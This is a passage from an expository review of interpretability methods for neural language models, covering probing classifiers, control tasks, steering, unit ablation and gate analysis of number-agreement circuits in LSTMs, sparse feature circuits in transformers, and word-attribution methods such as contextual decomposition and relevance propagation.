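Giulianelli and colleagues call this a very large effect, but on the original sentences the model got 35 right instead of 32. On the meaningless ones it got 18 more right. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model originally gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The intervention reversed this, mostly by making "suggest" less likely, and barely changed the probabilities of the other words in the sentence.

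After the intervention, classifiers remained more accurate at later steps, even on the gates, which the researchers had not edited. Changing the state along the classifier's direction changed which verb the model preferred, which is better evidence that the network uses the information than classifier accuracy alone.

The nudge requires the correct answer, so it is a test of the representation, not a way to improve the model's grammar. Giulianelli and colleagues also did not report the effect of a nudge of the same size in a random direction or towards the wrong number. If the direction encodes grammatical number, nudging towards the wrong number should lower accuracy.

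Later work on transformers avoids the need for the correct answer. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an edit for several models, including GPT-2 and Gemma-2, that reflects the state across the midpoint of a number direction $q$:

$$h' = h - 2\,\big(q \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,q$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. This should turn a singular state into a plural one and the reverse, whatever the right verb is.

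### When the classifier learns the task itself

A classifier can predict a property accurately even if the network never computed it. If the state preserves which word the network has just read, a flexible classifier can memorise which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a classifier can memorise. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same in every sentence, and train the same kind of classifier to predict these tags. The tags follow no rule, so the classifier has to learn them word by word. A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

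They tested classifiers on ELMo, a set of word representations taken from a two-layer LSTM that reads text in both directions. The table gives results as percentages.

| Classifier | States | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | First layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | First layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
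| Linear | Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first three classifiers are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such classifiers, did not help consistently. Using very few hidden units, training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights did.

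Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. By accuracy, the first layer represents parts of speech better than the second, which barely beats an untrained network. But the classifier on the second layer is the most selective, probably because the exact word is harder to recover from that layer. More of that classifier's accuracy must therefore come from what the network has computed.

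Control tasks have limits too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that predicted random tags with 74.48 per cent accuracy, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume the states contain nothing useful for predicting random tags, but the states do contain the word's identity. Low selectivity therefore shows only that memorising words could explain a probe's accuracy.

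The control should match the shortcut a probe could use in its task. A probe for subject number might read only the most recent word, so *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) bases its control label on the last token before the verb, ignoring the true number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position, because a state's position in a chain of reasoning already helps predict the label in its data. It shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes did better than the shuffled-label probes in all 50 main cases.

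### Decodable but unused

Even a highly selective classifier shows only that information is present in the hidden states. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied an LSTM trained to restore missing suffixes in Basque, and found that classifiers could largely read the necessary grammatical information from its states even when the LSTM chose the wrong suffix. Giulianelli and colleagues, by contrast, found that the states encoded the information less well in sentences the model got wrong. The Basque result should be treated with some caution because its classifiers had two hidden layers, and Hewitt and Liang found that such classifiers can memorise a great deal.

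*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the hidden state. The analyst finds the directions from which linear classifiers can read the property, projects them out of the state, and measures how much worse the model predicts words. Removing the same number of random directions provides a comparison. High classifier accuracy did not imply that the model was using the property. The model may have already used the information in an earlier layer.

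*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that probes can miss states that affect a model's output and detect states that don't. The study trained a vision transformer to count up to ten objects in an image, then copied activations from one image's run into another's and checked whether the count changed. In the middle layers, copying the activation of a single object could change the answer from 1 to 2, although a probe there read the count poorly. In the final layers, probes on the objects were over 90 per cent accurate, but copying those activations had no effect on the count.

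Even if a probe's direction affects a model's output, the features that contribute most to that direction may not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B and broke its direction down into sparse autoencoder features. Only two of the 16 features that best matched the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating the same number of features found only on the probe's list reversed it on 6 per cent, and ablating random features on 1 per cent. The gap was smaller on held-out data, at 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. The study covers one probe in one model.

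### The best direction to read and the best direction to push

Giulianelli and colleagues moved the state along $w$, the direction their classifier used to read number, which may not be the direction in which singular and plural states differ. Suppose that unit 1 holds the number signal plus some noise, and unit 2 holds only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the noise, so $w = (1, -1)$. But singular and plural states differ on average only in unit 1, along $(1, 0)$. Moving a state along $w$ also changes unit 2, which does not encode number, and may disturb whatever the network uses that unit for.

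Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average states of the two classes and $\Sigma$ describes how states vary within each class, they studied the family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ corrects for noise, as in the two-unit example, and a very large one gives the plain difference of averages. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of averages than the best reading directions in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. They computed these directions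 from a formula, so the result may not hold for every trained classifier. Still, it suggests that nudging Giulianelli and colleagues' LSTM along the difference of averages might have helped more.

An intervention can also fail because the model does not turn the information into words at the layer being changed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applied each model's output layer directly to its intermediate states. Steering worked best at layers where the output layer gave the right answer, and had no effect where a probe could find the concept but the output layer could not. That may be why using probes to steer a language model on medical questions left its accuracy close to the original 65.1 per cent in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026). One of the strongest settings lowered it to 61.4 per cent.

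Probe accuracy is not a reliable guide to where to intervene either. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that, across layers of the speech model Whisper, the accuracy of a probe for the speaker's sex had almost no correlation (0.004) with how much steering at that layer helped. In HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation for the speaker's age was 0.64.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

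Intervening on a direction, like ablating a unit, can do general damage, and it can also leave some of the property in the state. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found a tradeoff between these two problems in all the leading methods. Methods that switch a property to another value, as the nudge does, changed it more completely than methods that remove it.

A control task can help check an intervention for unwanted effects. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) keeps the agreement sentences the same but replaces the correct and incorrect verbs with arbitrary words. An intervention that acts on grammatical number should not work on these words. If it does, it may be able to push the model towards any word.

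Finally, intervening on a whole state does not identify the units responsible. Giulianelli and colleagues edited four vectors of 650 values each, so the improvement might have come from changing a handful of those 2,600 values or from small changes spread over most of the network. The intervention also does not explain how the LSTM protects the subject's number from the nouns that follow, because that depends on the gates of the cells that store that number.

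## Tracing number agreement through single units and their gates

Lakretz and colleagues searched the same English LSTM, one unit at a time, for the cells that store the subject's number. They then worked backwards from these cells to the gates that protect the stored number, and then to the weights that control those gates.

### Ablating each unit in turn

Lakretz et al. (2019) set each of the LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and reran the agreement tests. The test sentences ranged from "the boy greets" to "the boy near the car kindly greets". Zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on sentences where a noun between the subject and verb differed from the subject in number. No other unit had this effect. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10 points.

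| Start of sentence | Intact model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Removing unit 776 lowers agreement accuracy only when the subject is plural, and removing unit 988 only when it is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. Both are in the second layer. Without unit 776, accuracy fell even on sentences with no second noun before the verb, such as "the boys openly and deliberately greet", where it dropped from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent. The network's other records of number therefore seem to fade with distance from the subject as well as with interference from other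 nouns.

Ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected. Ablating unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so an analyst who tested only natural sentences would have missed it.

### Following the gates word by word

A cell that stores the subject's number has to write it at the subject and hold it unchanged through later nouns. The next table shows how the singular unit could do this with ideal gates on "the boy near the cars". The last column gives the cell's value if the subject is "boys" instead. In that case the input gate stays closed at the subject, while the forget gate still clears the old value.

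| Word | Input gate | Forget gate | Cell value | Cell value with "boys" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| near | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| cars | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The output gate opens at "cars", the last word before the verb, so $h = \tanh(-1) = -0.76$ when the model predicts the verb. Suppose the unit's output weights are −1 for "greets" and +1 for "greet". The unit then adds 0.76 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.76 from that of "greet", which multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by $e^{1.52}$, or about 4.6. After "boys", $h$ is 0 and the unit adds nothing to either score.

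The real units come close to this. When the subject has the number a unit tracks, the unit's cell value falls below −1 and stays there until the verb. The output weights of both units form separate groups for singular and plural verbs, with signs that match the negative cell values, while two arbitrary units show no such split. This also explains why ablating unit 988 has little effect on sentences with plural subjects, where the unit should already be close to zero.

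The input gates depart from the ideal in one way, staying partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car doors", where the second noun carries the number.

### Units that follow the latest noun

Ten other units in the second layer carry number, which is why no single ablation hurt the model on "the boy greets". Lakretz and colleagues call them short-range units. Their output weights separate singular from plural verb forms, as those of units 776 and 988 do. Each unit's value encodes the subject's number when the model reads the subject, but if a noun of the other number follows, the value switches to match it. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten.

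The model's choice of verb depends on a sum over all these units,

$$\sum_j h_j\,(v_{\text{right},j} - v_{\text{wrong},j})$$

After "the boy near the cars", the singular unit adds to the sum that decides between "greets" and "greet", and the short-range units subtract from it. If the singular unit contributes 1.5 and each of ten short-range units contributes −0.1, the total is 0.5 and the model chooses "greets". If each short-range unit contributes −0.2 instead, the total is −0.5 and the model chooses "greet", although the singular unit has the same value.

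Lakretz and colleagues found by inspection that units 776 and 988 nearly always held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the short-range units but left open why those units sometimes outweigh 776 and 988. They did not report how often this happened or how much each unit contributed to the sum, which could be calculated from the weights and activations. Their observation also seems to conflict with the finding by Giulianelli and colleagues that, in sentences the model got wrong, classifiers already decoded the number poorly at the subject. Both could be true if the classifiers relied mostly on units other than 776 and 988.

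### A unit that stays on from subject to verb

The gates of units 776 and 988 have to open at the subject and shut at other nouns, so something in the network must distinguish the subject from other nouns. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure, which they measured by syntactic depth, the number of phrases open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth tends to increase with position in the sentence, so they sampled 4,033 word positions such that the two were not correlated.

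A linear regression on all the hidden units predicted depth with an $R^2$ of 0.85 on test data. A few units had weights more than three standard deviations from the average, and Lakretz and colleagues call these syntax units. Because correlated units can make such weights misleading, they ablated the whole group and compared the damage with that from ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size. In five tests on sentences with intervening nouns, the p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.052. Only the smallest would remain significant after a strict correction for five tests, so the evidence that the group affects agreement is moderate.

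The cell value of unit 1150, one of the syntax units, rose from the subject to the main verb and then dropped abruptly, even when adverbs, a prepositional phrase, or relative clauses with their own verbs came in between. Syntactic depth rises and falls within such stretches, so the unit is better described as marking that the main verb is still to come than as tracking depth. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the other syntax units.

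In the constructed sentences, the subject is always the first noun, so the plots cannot distinguish a unit that marks the subject from one that switches on at the first noun, the shortcut that Kuncoro and colleagues had warned about. But unit 1150 did not drop inside the relative clauses, so it does not simply switch off at the next verb.

### Reading the weights into the gates

Each gate of a number unit receives a weighted sum of the second layer's 650 hidden values from the previous step. To compare these connections, Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity, since a large weight from a unit with low activity has little effect. They then converted each product to a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations. These are the scores for the connections from unit 1150.

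| Connection from 1150 to | Plural unit (776) | Singular unit (988) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

If the 650 values followed a bell curve, the most extreme would be around 3. Unit 1150 is positive between subject and verb, so it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored grammatical number and blocks new input. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes both gates the other way, and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

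The two number units also connect to each other, with positive weights into both gates. A number unit takes a negative value when active, so an active plural unit lowers the singular unit's gates, and vice versa. This makes both units less likely to be active at once.

The weights show how unit 1150 could influence the gates, but each gate also depends on the current word, through the first layer, and on a bias. Lakretz and colleagues ablated the syntax units only as a group. They did not report ablating 1150 alone or cutting its connections to the gates, which would directly test whether it controls them. The paper also does not explain what switches 1150 on and off, which is arguably the most grammatical part of the circuit.

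### Influence along paths

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, examined the same model and sentences with gradients instead of ablation. They measured $q$, the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. To isolate the subject's number, they started from the vector halfway between "boy" and "boys", moved it in small steps to the actual noun, and added up the effect on $q$. By the chain rule, the influence of the subject's vector $x$ is a sum over all paths through the network,

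$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \ \prod_{n_1 \to n_2} \frac{\partial n_2}{\partial n_1}$$

where each product runs over the connections on one path. Along the cell state, the slope from one step to the next is simply the forget gate. If that gate is 0.99 at three words in a row, 97 per cent of the influence gets through, and if it is 0.5, only 12.5 per cent does.

"The boy greets" has 16 paths through the gates and states, while "the boy near the cars kindly greets" has 41,561. In every sentence type, the same path carried the largest share of the positive influence. This path enters the first layer's cell through the candidate, passes up to the second layer's candidate, stays in the second layer's cell until the word before the verb, and leaves through the hidden state. Its share was 47 per cent in "the boy greets" but 3 per cent in the longest sentences with plural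 subjects. Even 3 per cent is over a thousand times what the path would carry if the influence were divided equally, but the other paths together carried most of the positive influence in those sentences.

Lu and colleagues then tested the path by fixing other parts of the network at their average values. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of singular and plural nouns.

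| Parts left free to vary | "the boy near the car" | "the boy near the car kindly" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 87 | 96 |
| Subject's main path only | 70 | 69 |
| All but the subject's main path | 51 | 55 |
| All but the intervening noun's main path | 93 | 99 |

Without the subject's main path, the model was close to guessing, but the path alone recovered only about half of the gap between guessing and full accuracy. Even this estimate may be too high because all the sentences in a set have the same structure. The average gate values could therefore already open and close the gates at the right words, whereas in ordinary text the network has to work out when to do so.

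The last row helps explain why the model makes mistakes. An intervening noun's number travels along the same kind of path as the subject's. Blocking the intervening noun's path raised accuracy on "the boy near the cars" from 74 to 94 per cent, although 74 is well below the 87.2 that Lakretz and colleagues report for the same condition. The subject's influence was no weaker in the difficult sentences, so, as Lakretz and colleagues had suspected, the errors come from the intervening noun's opposing signal and not from a loss of the subject's.

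When Lu and colleagues divided the second layer's part of the path among its 650 cells, units 776 and 988 stood out again, but both were influential whether the subject was singular or plural. The disagreement with ablation may come from the two methods' different baselines. Ablation sets a unit to zero, which is close to the singular unit's usual value after a plural subject. Lu and colleagues start from a noun halfway between singular and plural, which probably leaves the singular unit partly on. Moving from there to a plural noun switches the unit off and so favours the plural verb.

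This may also explain why accuracy on "the boy near the cars" fell no lower than 54.2 per cent without unit 988. A model that relied only on the latest noun would nearly always choose the plural verb there, but the plural unit is still off, which favours the singular.

Lu and colleagues also found that the two units were the most influential in "the boy greets", and concluded that only these two matter at short range. Their high rank doesn't establish this, because several short-range units can each have less influence and still compensate for the loss of either number unit, as the ablations suggest.

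### Other seeds, other languages and gender

A circuit found in one trained network could be an accident of its starting weights. To check this, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, took an Italian LSTM of the same size and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much damage ablating each one alone caused, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten.

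In the original Italian model, the most important unit, 815, had a smaller effect than its English counterparts. Ablating it lowered accuracy on plural subjects with a singular intervening noun from 94 to 75 per cent. No single ablation brought any of the 20 models to chance, but ablating the top two units did so on average, and every model reached chance with fewer than four ablated. With more units ablated, accuracy fell to around 10 per cent, so the models chose the singular verb almost every time. Singular seems to be the default in Italian, and the stored signal mainly overrides it. In English, the bias was towards the plural verb.

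The gates behaved much as in English in 19 of the 20 models. Seven of these used one unit for both singular and plural, like unit 815, which is positive for plural and negative for singular. The others used units that respond to only singular or only plural. The gating pattern therefore recurs across training runs, while the way units encode number varies. Lakretz and colleagues lacked the resources to look for syntax units in Italian, so there is much less evidence for a unit like 1150.

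The Italian models also had units for gender. In "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" (the boy next to the mother is handsome), the adjective has to match the masculine "bambino", not the feminine "madre". Ablating three units brought accuracy close to chance for both masculine and feminine subjects, so gender showed no default like the one found for number.

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, did find a default gender in French. They trained eight LSTMs, again with 1,300 units each, and tested whether adjectives and past participles matched the noun, with up to 11 words in between. Ablating a single unit lowered accuracy by over 40 per cent in some sentences that contained a noun of the other gender. Accuracy fell far more for feminine nouns than for masculine ones, which suggests that the networks treat masculine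 as the default and store feminine explicitly.

The units differed from seed to seed. Some models had one gender unit for singular nouns and another for plural nouns, while others had a single unit for both. The paper reports one to five critical units per model in its abstract but two or three in the text. Its plots highlight units whose effect is more than three standard deviations below the average. If the effects followed a bell curve, one or two of 1,300 units would pass that cutoff by chance in each test, so the size of a drop is better evidence than whether the unit is highlighted.

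### Predicting where the circuit fails

If only a few units store a subject's number, a second subject that appears before the first subject's verb should cause agreement errors. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four kinds of Italian sentence, given here in English. The results are for the inner verb when the two subjects differ in number.

| Sentence type | Example | Model's performance |
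|---|---|---|
| One after the other, short | the son says that the boy **loves** | Almost no errors |
| One after the other, long | the son says that the friend next to the boy **knows** | Almost no errors |
| Nested, short | the son that the boy **observes** avoids | Many errors, but better than chance |
| Nested, long | the son that the girl next to the fathers **loves** avoids | Worse than chance |

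When one clause follows the other, unit 815 returns to zero after the first verb and can then store the second subject's number. In the nested sentences it holds the outer subject's number throughout, so it favours the wrong form at the inner verb. In the short version, the short-range units can still supply the inner subject's number because the verb comes right after that subject. In the long version, they have switched to the number of the noun in between. In a sentence such as "the boys that the farmer near the fathers watches", both mechanisms would favour a plural verb.

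Lakretz and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of units, but the plots suggest a more specific cause. The second-ranked unit also stored only the outer subject's number. Extra units would not help if their gates all opened at the same noun. The network would need a second set of units with gates that respond to the inner subject, and sentences that require this are rare in the training text.

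Lakretz and colleagues also gave these sentences to 61 Italian speakers, who read them one word at a time and reported any mistake. As predicted, people missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is always further from its subject. But lengthening the inner dependency did not significantly worsen their performance, and they were still marginally above chance on the hardest sentences (p = 0.028). Lakretz and colleagues suggest that models can handle one long dependency at a time, while people can handle two.

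The comparison between the model and people is imprecise because the model chose between two verb forms, while people had to notice a wrong one. A reader who tended to answer "correct" would miss many errors without confusing the two subjects. The prediction for the model is better supported, since it was based on the units' behaviour and the model then failed on the sentences where it was expected to fail.

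### Agreement circuits in transformers

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the equivalent circuit in Pythia-70M, a small transformer, using sparse autoencoder features. They paired sentences that differ only in the subject's number and estimated, from gradients, how much the verb preference would change if a feature took its value from the other sentence. They kept the features with large effects and fixed everything else at its average. Their measure of success is faithfulness,

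$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the preference for one verb form over the other, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything fixed. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 single units to account for half of it. Marks and colleagues measured this from the third layer upwards, because earlier features respond to particular words and may not carry over to new sentences.

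These counts don't compare directly with the LSTM's two number units. A node here is a feature at one position in the sentence, so a unit that holds its value over five words would count as five nodes. Some nodes are also error terms, whole vectors of what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with single units unfair. Their hand-annotated circuit for agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. If the whole model gave the right verb a log probability 4 units higher than the wrong verb's, and the fixed model gave both verbs the same probability, this circuit would give a difference of 0.84. The odds in favour of the right verb would then be about 2 to 1 instead of 55 to 1.

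The parts of the circuit nonetheless resemble those in the LSTM. Some features detect the subject's number, others mark the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause, and others raise the probability of singular or plural verbs. The circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses share over 85 per cent of their features, and the LSTM's unit 1150 also behaved similarly across both structures. Here, though, attention copies the subject's number directly to the position just before the verb.

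*RelP* (2025) estimates these effects in another way and, using the same autoencoders, also finds that small feature circuits capture much of the agreement behaviour. But the gap between features and single units may be narrower than the first comparison implied. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), circuits built from the activations of a transformer's feed-forward layers can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. The same paper studies how agreement in the larger Pythia-1b varies through training and across random seeds, a question that Lakretz and colleagues left open for their LSTM. As training proceeds, fewer neurons control agreement, and their connections change when a different attention head takes over moving the subject's number.

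## Attributing a prediction to earlier words

The search for number units started with the network's internals, but an analyst can also start with a single prediction and work out how much each earlier word contributed to it. Lu and colleagues did this only for the subject's grammatical number. More general methods score every earlier word, without labels or a hypothesis about what the network stores.

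Attributing an LSTM's prediction to earlier words is difficult because the network multiplies its signals by gates whose values depend on other words. In "the boy near the cars", the word "boy" supplies the grammatical number, and the later words help to keep it through their effect on the gates. The equations don't determine how to divide the credit between "boy" and the later words, so every attribution method needs a rule for doing so.

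### Splitting every state into two parts

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition. The analyst chooses a word or phrase, runs the LSTM as usual and splits both of its states at every step:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

Here $\beta$ is the part due to the phrase alone, and $\gamma$ is everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. The score for output $k$ is $v_k \cdot h_T$, so it splits the same way, and $v_k \cdot \beta_T$ is the phrase's contribution.

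Multiplying by a weight matrix keeps the two parts separate, but tanh and the logistic function do not. Murdoch and colleagues therefore add the terms inside the function one at a time, record how much each raises the result, and average over all the orders. If $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the total to divide is $\tanh(1.5) = 0.905$:

| Order | Share of β | Share of γ |
|---|---|---|
| β first | tanh(1) = 0.762 | 0.905 − 0.762 = 0.143 |
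| γ first | 0.905 − 0.462 = 0.443 | tanh(0.5) = 0.462 |
| Average | 0.602 | 0.303 |

The two averages add up to 0.905. This is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players.

The same averaging can split each gate into shares for the phrase, the other words and the bias. The cell update then becomes a sum of products of shares. Murdoch and colleagues put products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, into $\beta$, and products that involve any other word into $\gamma$. They left the output gate whole because splitting it did not improve the results.

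This rule can make a stored value seem to fade when it has not. Suppose a cell holds 1 after "boy", its forget gate stays at 1 through "near the cars", and these later words contribute half of the gate's value at each step. The cell still holds 1 at the end, but $\beta^c$ falls to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125 after each of these words, and $\gamma^c$ holds the rest.

### Phrases that disagree with the whole sentence

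Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on LSTMs they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. In "used to be my favorite", the method gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The four other methods they tried scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

For a larger test, they searched SST for reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74. The gradient multiplied by the word's vector reached 0.61, and blanking, which replaces a word's vector with zeros and measures the change in the output, reached 0.58. Integrated gradients, which sums gradients taken in small steps from a neutral input, reached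 0.33 and gave 87 per cent of the positive phrases a negative score.

Part of this gap arises because the methods measure different things. Blanking measures a word's effect in its context. The phrase "used to be my" is negative only if something good follows, so a negative score for "favorite" is reasonable. Contextual decomposition leaves such interactions out of the word's score, which is therefore closer to the word's meaning by itself. The SST labels also describe each phrase by itself, which favours contextual decomposition.

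The method can recover the interaction separately. For a phrase such as "isn't a bad film", Murdoch and colleagues computed

$$s(\text{isn't a bad film}) - s(\text{isn't}) - s(\text{a bad film})$$

where $s$ is the contribution of a phrase. This number was clearly different for negations that made a phrase positive and for those that made it negative, such as "isn't very interesting". With blanking, the two groups overlapped around zero. The LSTM had therefore learned something about negation beyond adding up the sentiment of words, and the decomposition could measure it without any labelled unit.

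### Passing relevance back from the output

Contextual decomposition needs a new forward pass for each word or phrase, while relevance propagation scores all the words in one forward and one backward pass. Relevance propagation came from image classification, and *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended it to LSTMs.

The analyst sets the relevance of the chosen output to its score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. If a unit's value is a weighted sum, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

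$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

If two inputs add 3 and −1, their sum is 2, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. The small constant $\epsilon$, set to 0.001 in the experiments, keeps the denominator away from zero. Scores can still be large when the inputs nearly cancel. For example, if they add 3 and −2.9, a relevance of 1 becomes about 30 and −29. The formula does not pass the bias's share of the relevance on to the inputs, so that share is lost. A version that divides it among the inputs did slightly worse.

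For a product of a gate and a signal, the rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate:

$$R_{\text{signal}} = R_j, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = 0$$

Arras and colleagues argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the next weighted sum gives the product little relevance to pass back.

Relevance shows which word supplied a cell's value but not what preserved it, so the analyst has to study the gates separately. The ideal singular unit in "the boy near the cars" is an example. After "boy", the cell only keeps its value, so all the relevance passes to the previous cell value. At "boy", the cell takes in a new value, so all the relevance passes to the candidate and from there to the candidate's inputs, including the word "boy". The words after "boy" receive no relevance through this cell, and neither does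 unit 1150, whose weights push the gates towards keeping the grammatical number.

Arras and colleagues tested the relevance scores by blanking out words in the input to a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST's five levels of sentiment. They blanked out up to five words in each of 1,849 sentences of at least ten words. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they started with the words that scored highest for the true class, which should lower accuracy. If it had been wrong, they started with the lowest-scoring words, which should raise accuracy by removing words that counted against the true class. In both cases, choosing words by relevance changed accuracy more than choosing them at random or by squared gradients.

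Squared gradients did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences. A square can't be negative, so the lowest scores go to words that hardly matter, such as "of" and "into", rather than to words that count against the true class. Relevance scores can be negative. When the network wrongly classified the sentence "ecks this one off your must-see list" as very positive, the relevance scores marked "must-see list" as evidence against the true class, very negative.

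### Singular and masculine as defaults

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, applied contextual decomposition to the English language model in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units. They generalised the method by letting the analyst choose which products count towards the phrase. For instance, following the idea behind Arras and colleagues' gate rule, they credited the phrase with its signal even when other words controlled the gate. With this choice, $\beta^c$ would stay at 1 in the fading example above.

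They could also compute the biases' share of the score by treating all the words as outside the phrase, so that the words affected only the gates. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the agreement test when only one share of the score at a time determines the choice of verb.

| Start of sentence | Whole model | Subject's share | Biases' share | Subject's share without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
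| the boy near the car | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The biases' share nearly always favours the singular verb, whatever the subject. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to singular and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb. Keeping only the subject's share raised accuracy on sentences like "the boys near Pat" from 68.9 to 98.3 per cent, so the subject's number was available in sentences that the model often got wrong.

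The biases favoured the singular in every sentence that began like "the boys near the car", which is evidence that the singular default is not an artefact of this calculation. A noun can act by opening a gate on a constant value, and the method attributes that value to the biases. If the singular unit worked this way, the method would attribute the effect of "boy" to the biases. But "boys" would keep the gate shut, so the biases would stop favouring the singular in sentences with "boys".

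Singular verbs still come from the subject as well as the default. All the scores in the table include the output layer's bias, which favours plural verbs. Without it, the subject's share alone gives the right verb in over 99 per cent of the singular sentences with a second noun. The two kinds of bias pull in opposite directions, which may also explain why Lakretz and colleagues found that this model leans towards the plural when it is unsure.

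Verb frequency in the training text does not directly explain the singular default, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common as the singular ones, though many of those "plural" forms are probably infinitives. The default might instead reflect that most subjects are singular, as they were in Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences.

For gender, Jumelet and colleagues used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", which the model can continue with "he" or "she". The table shows the percentage of cases in which it preferred "he", for nouns of unambiguous gender and for jobs associated with one gender only by stereotype.

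| Subject and object | Unambiguous nouns | Stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 100 |
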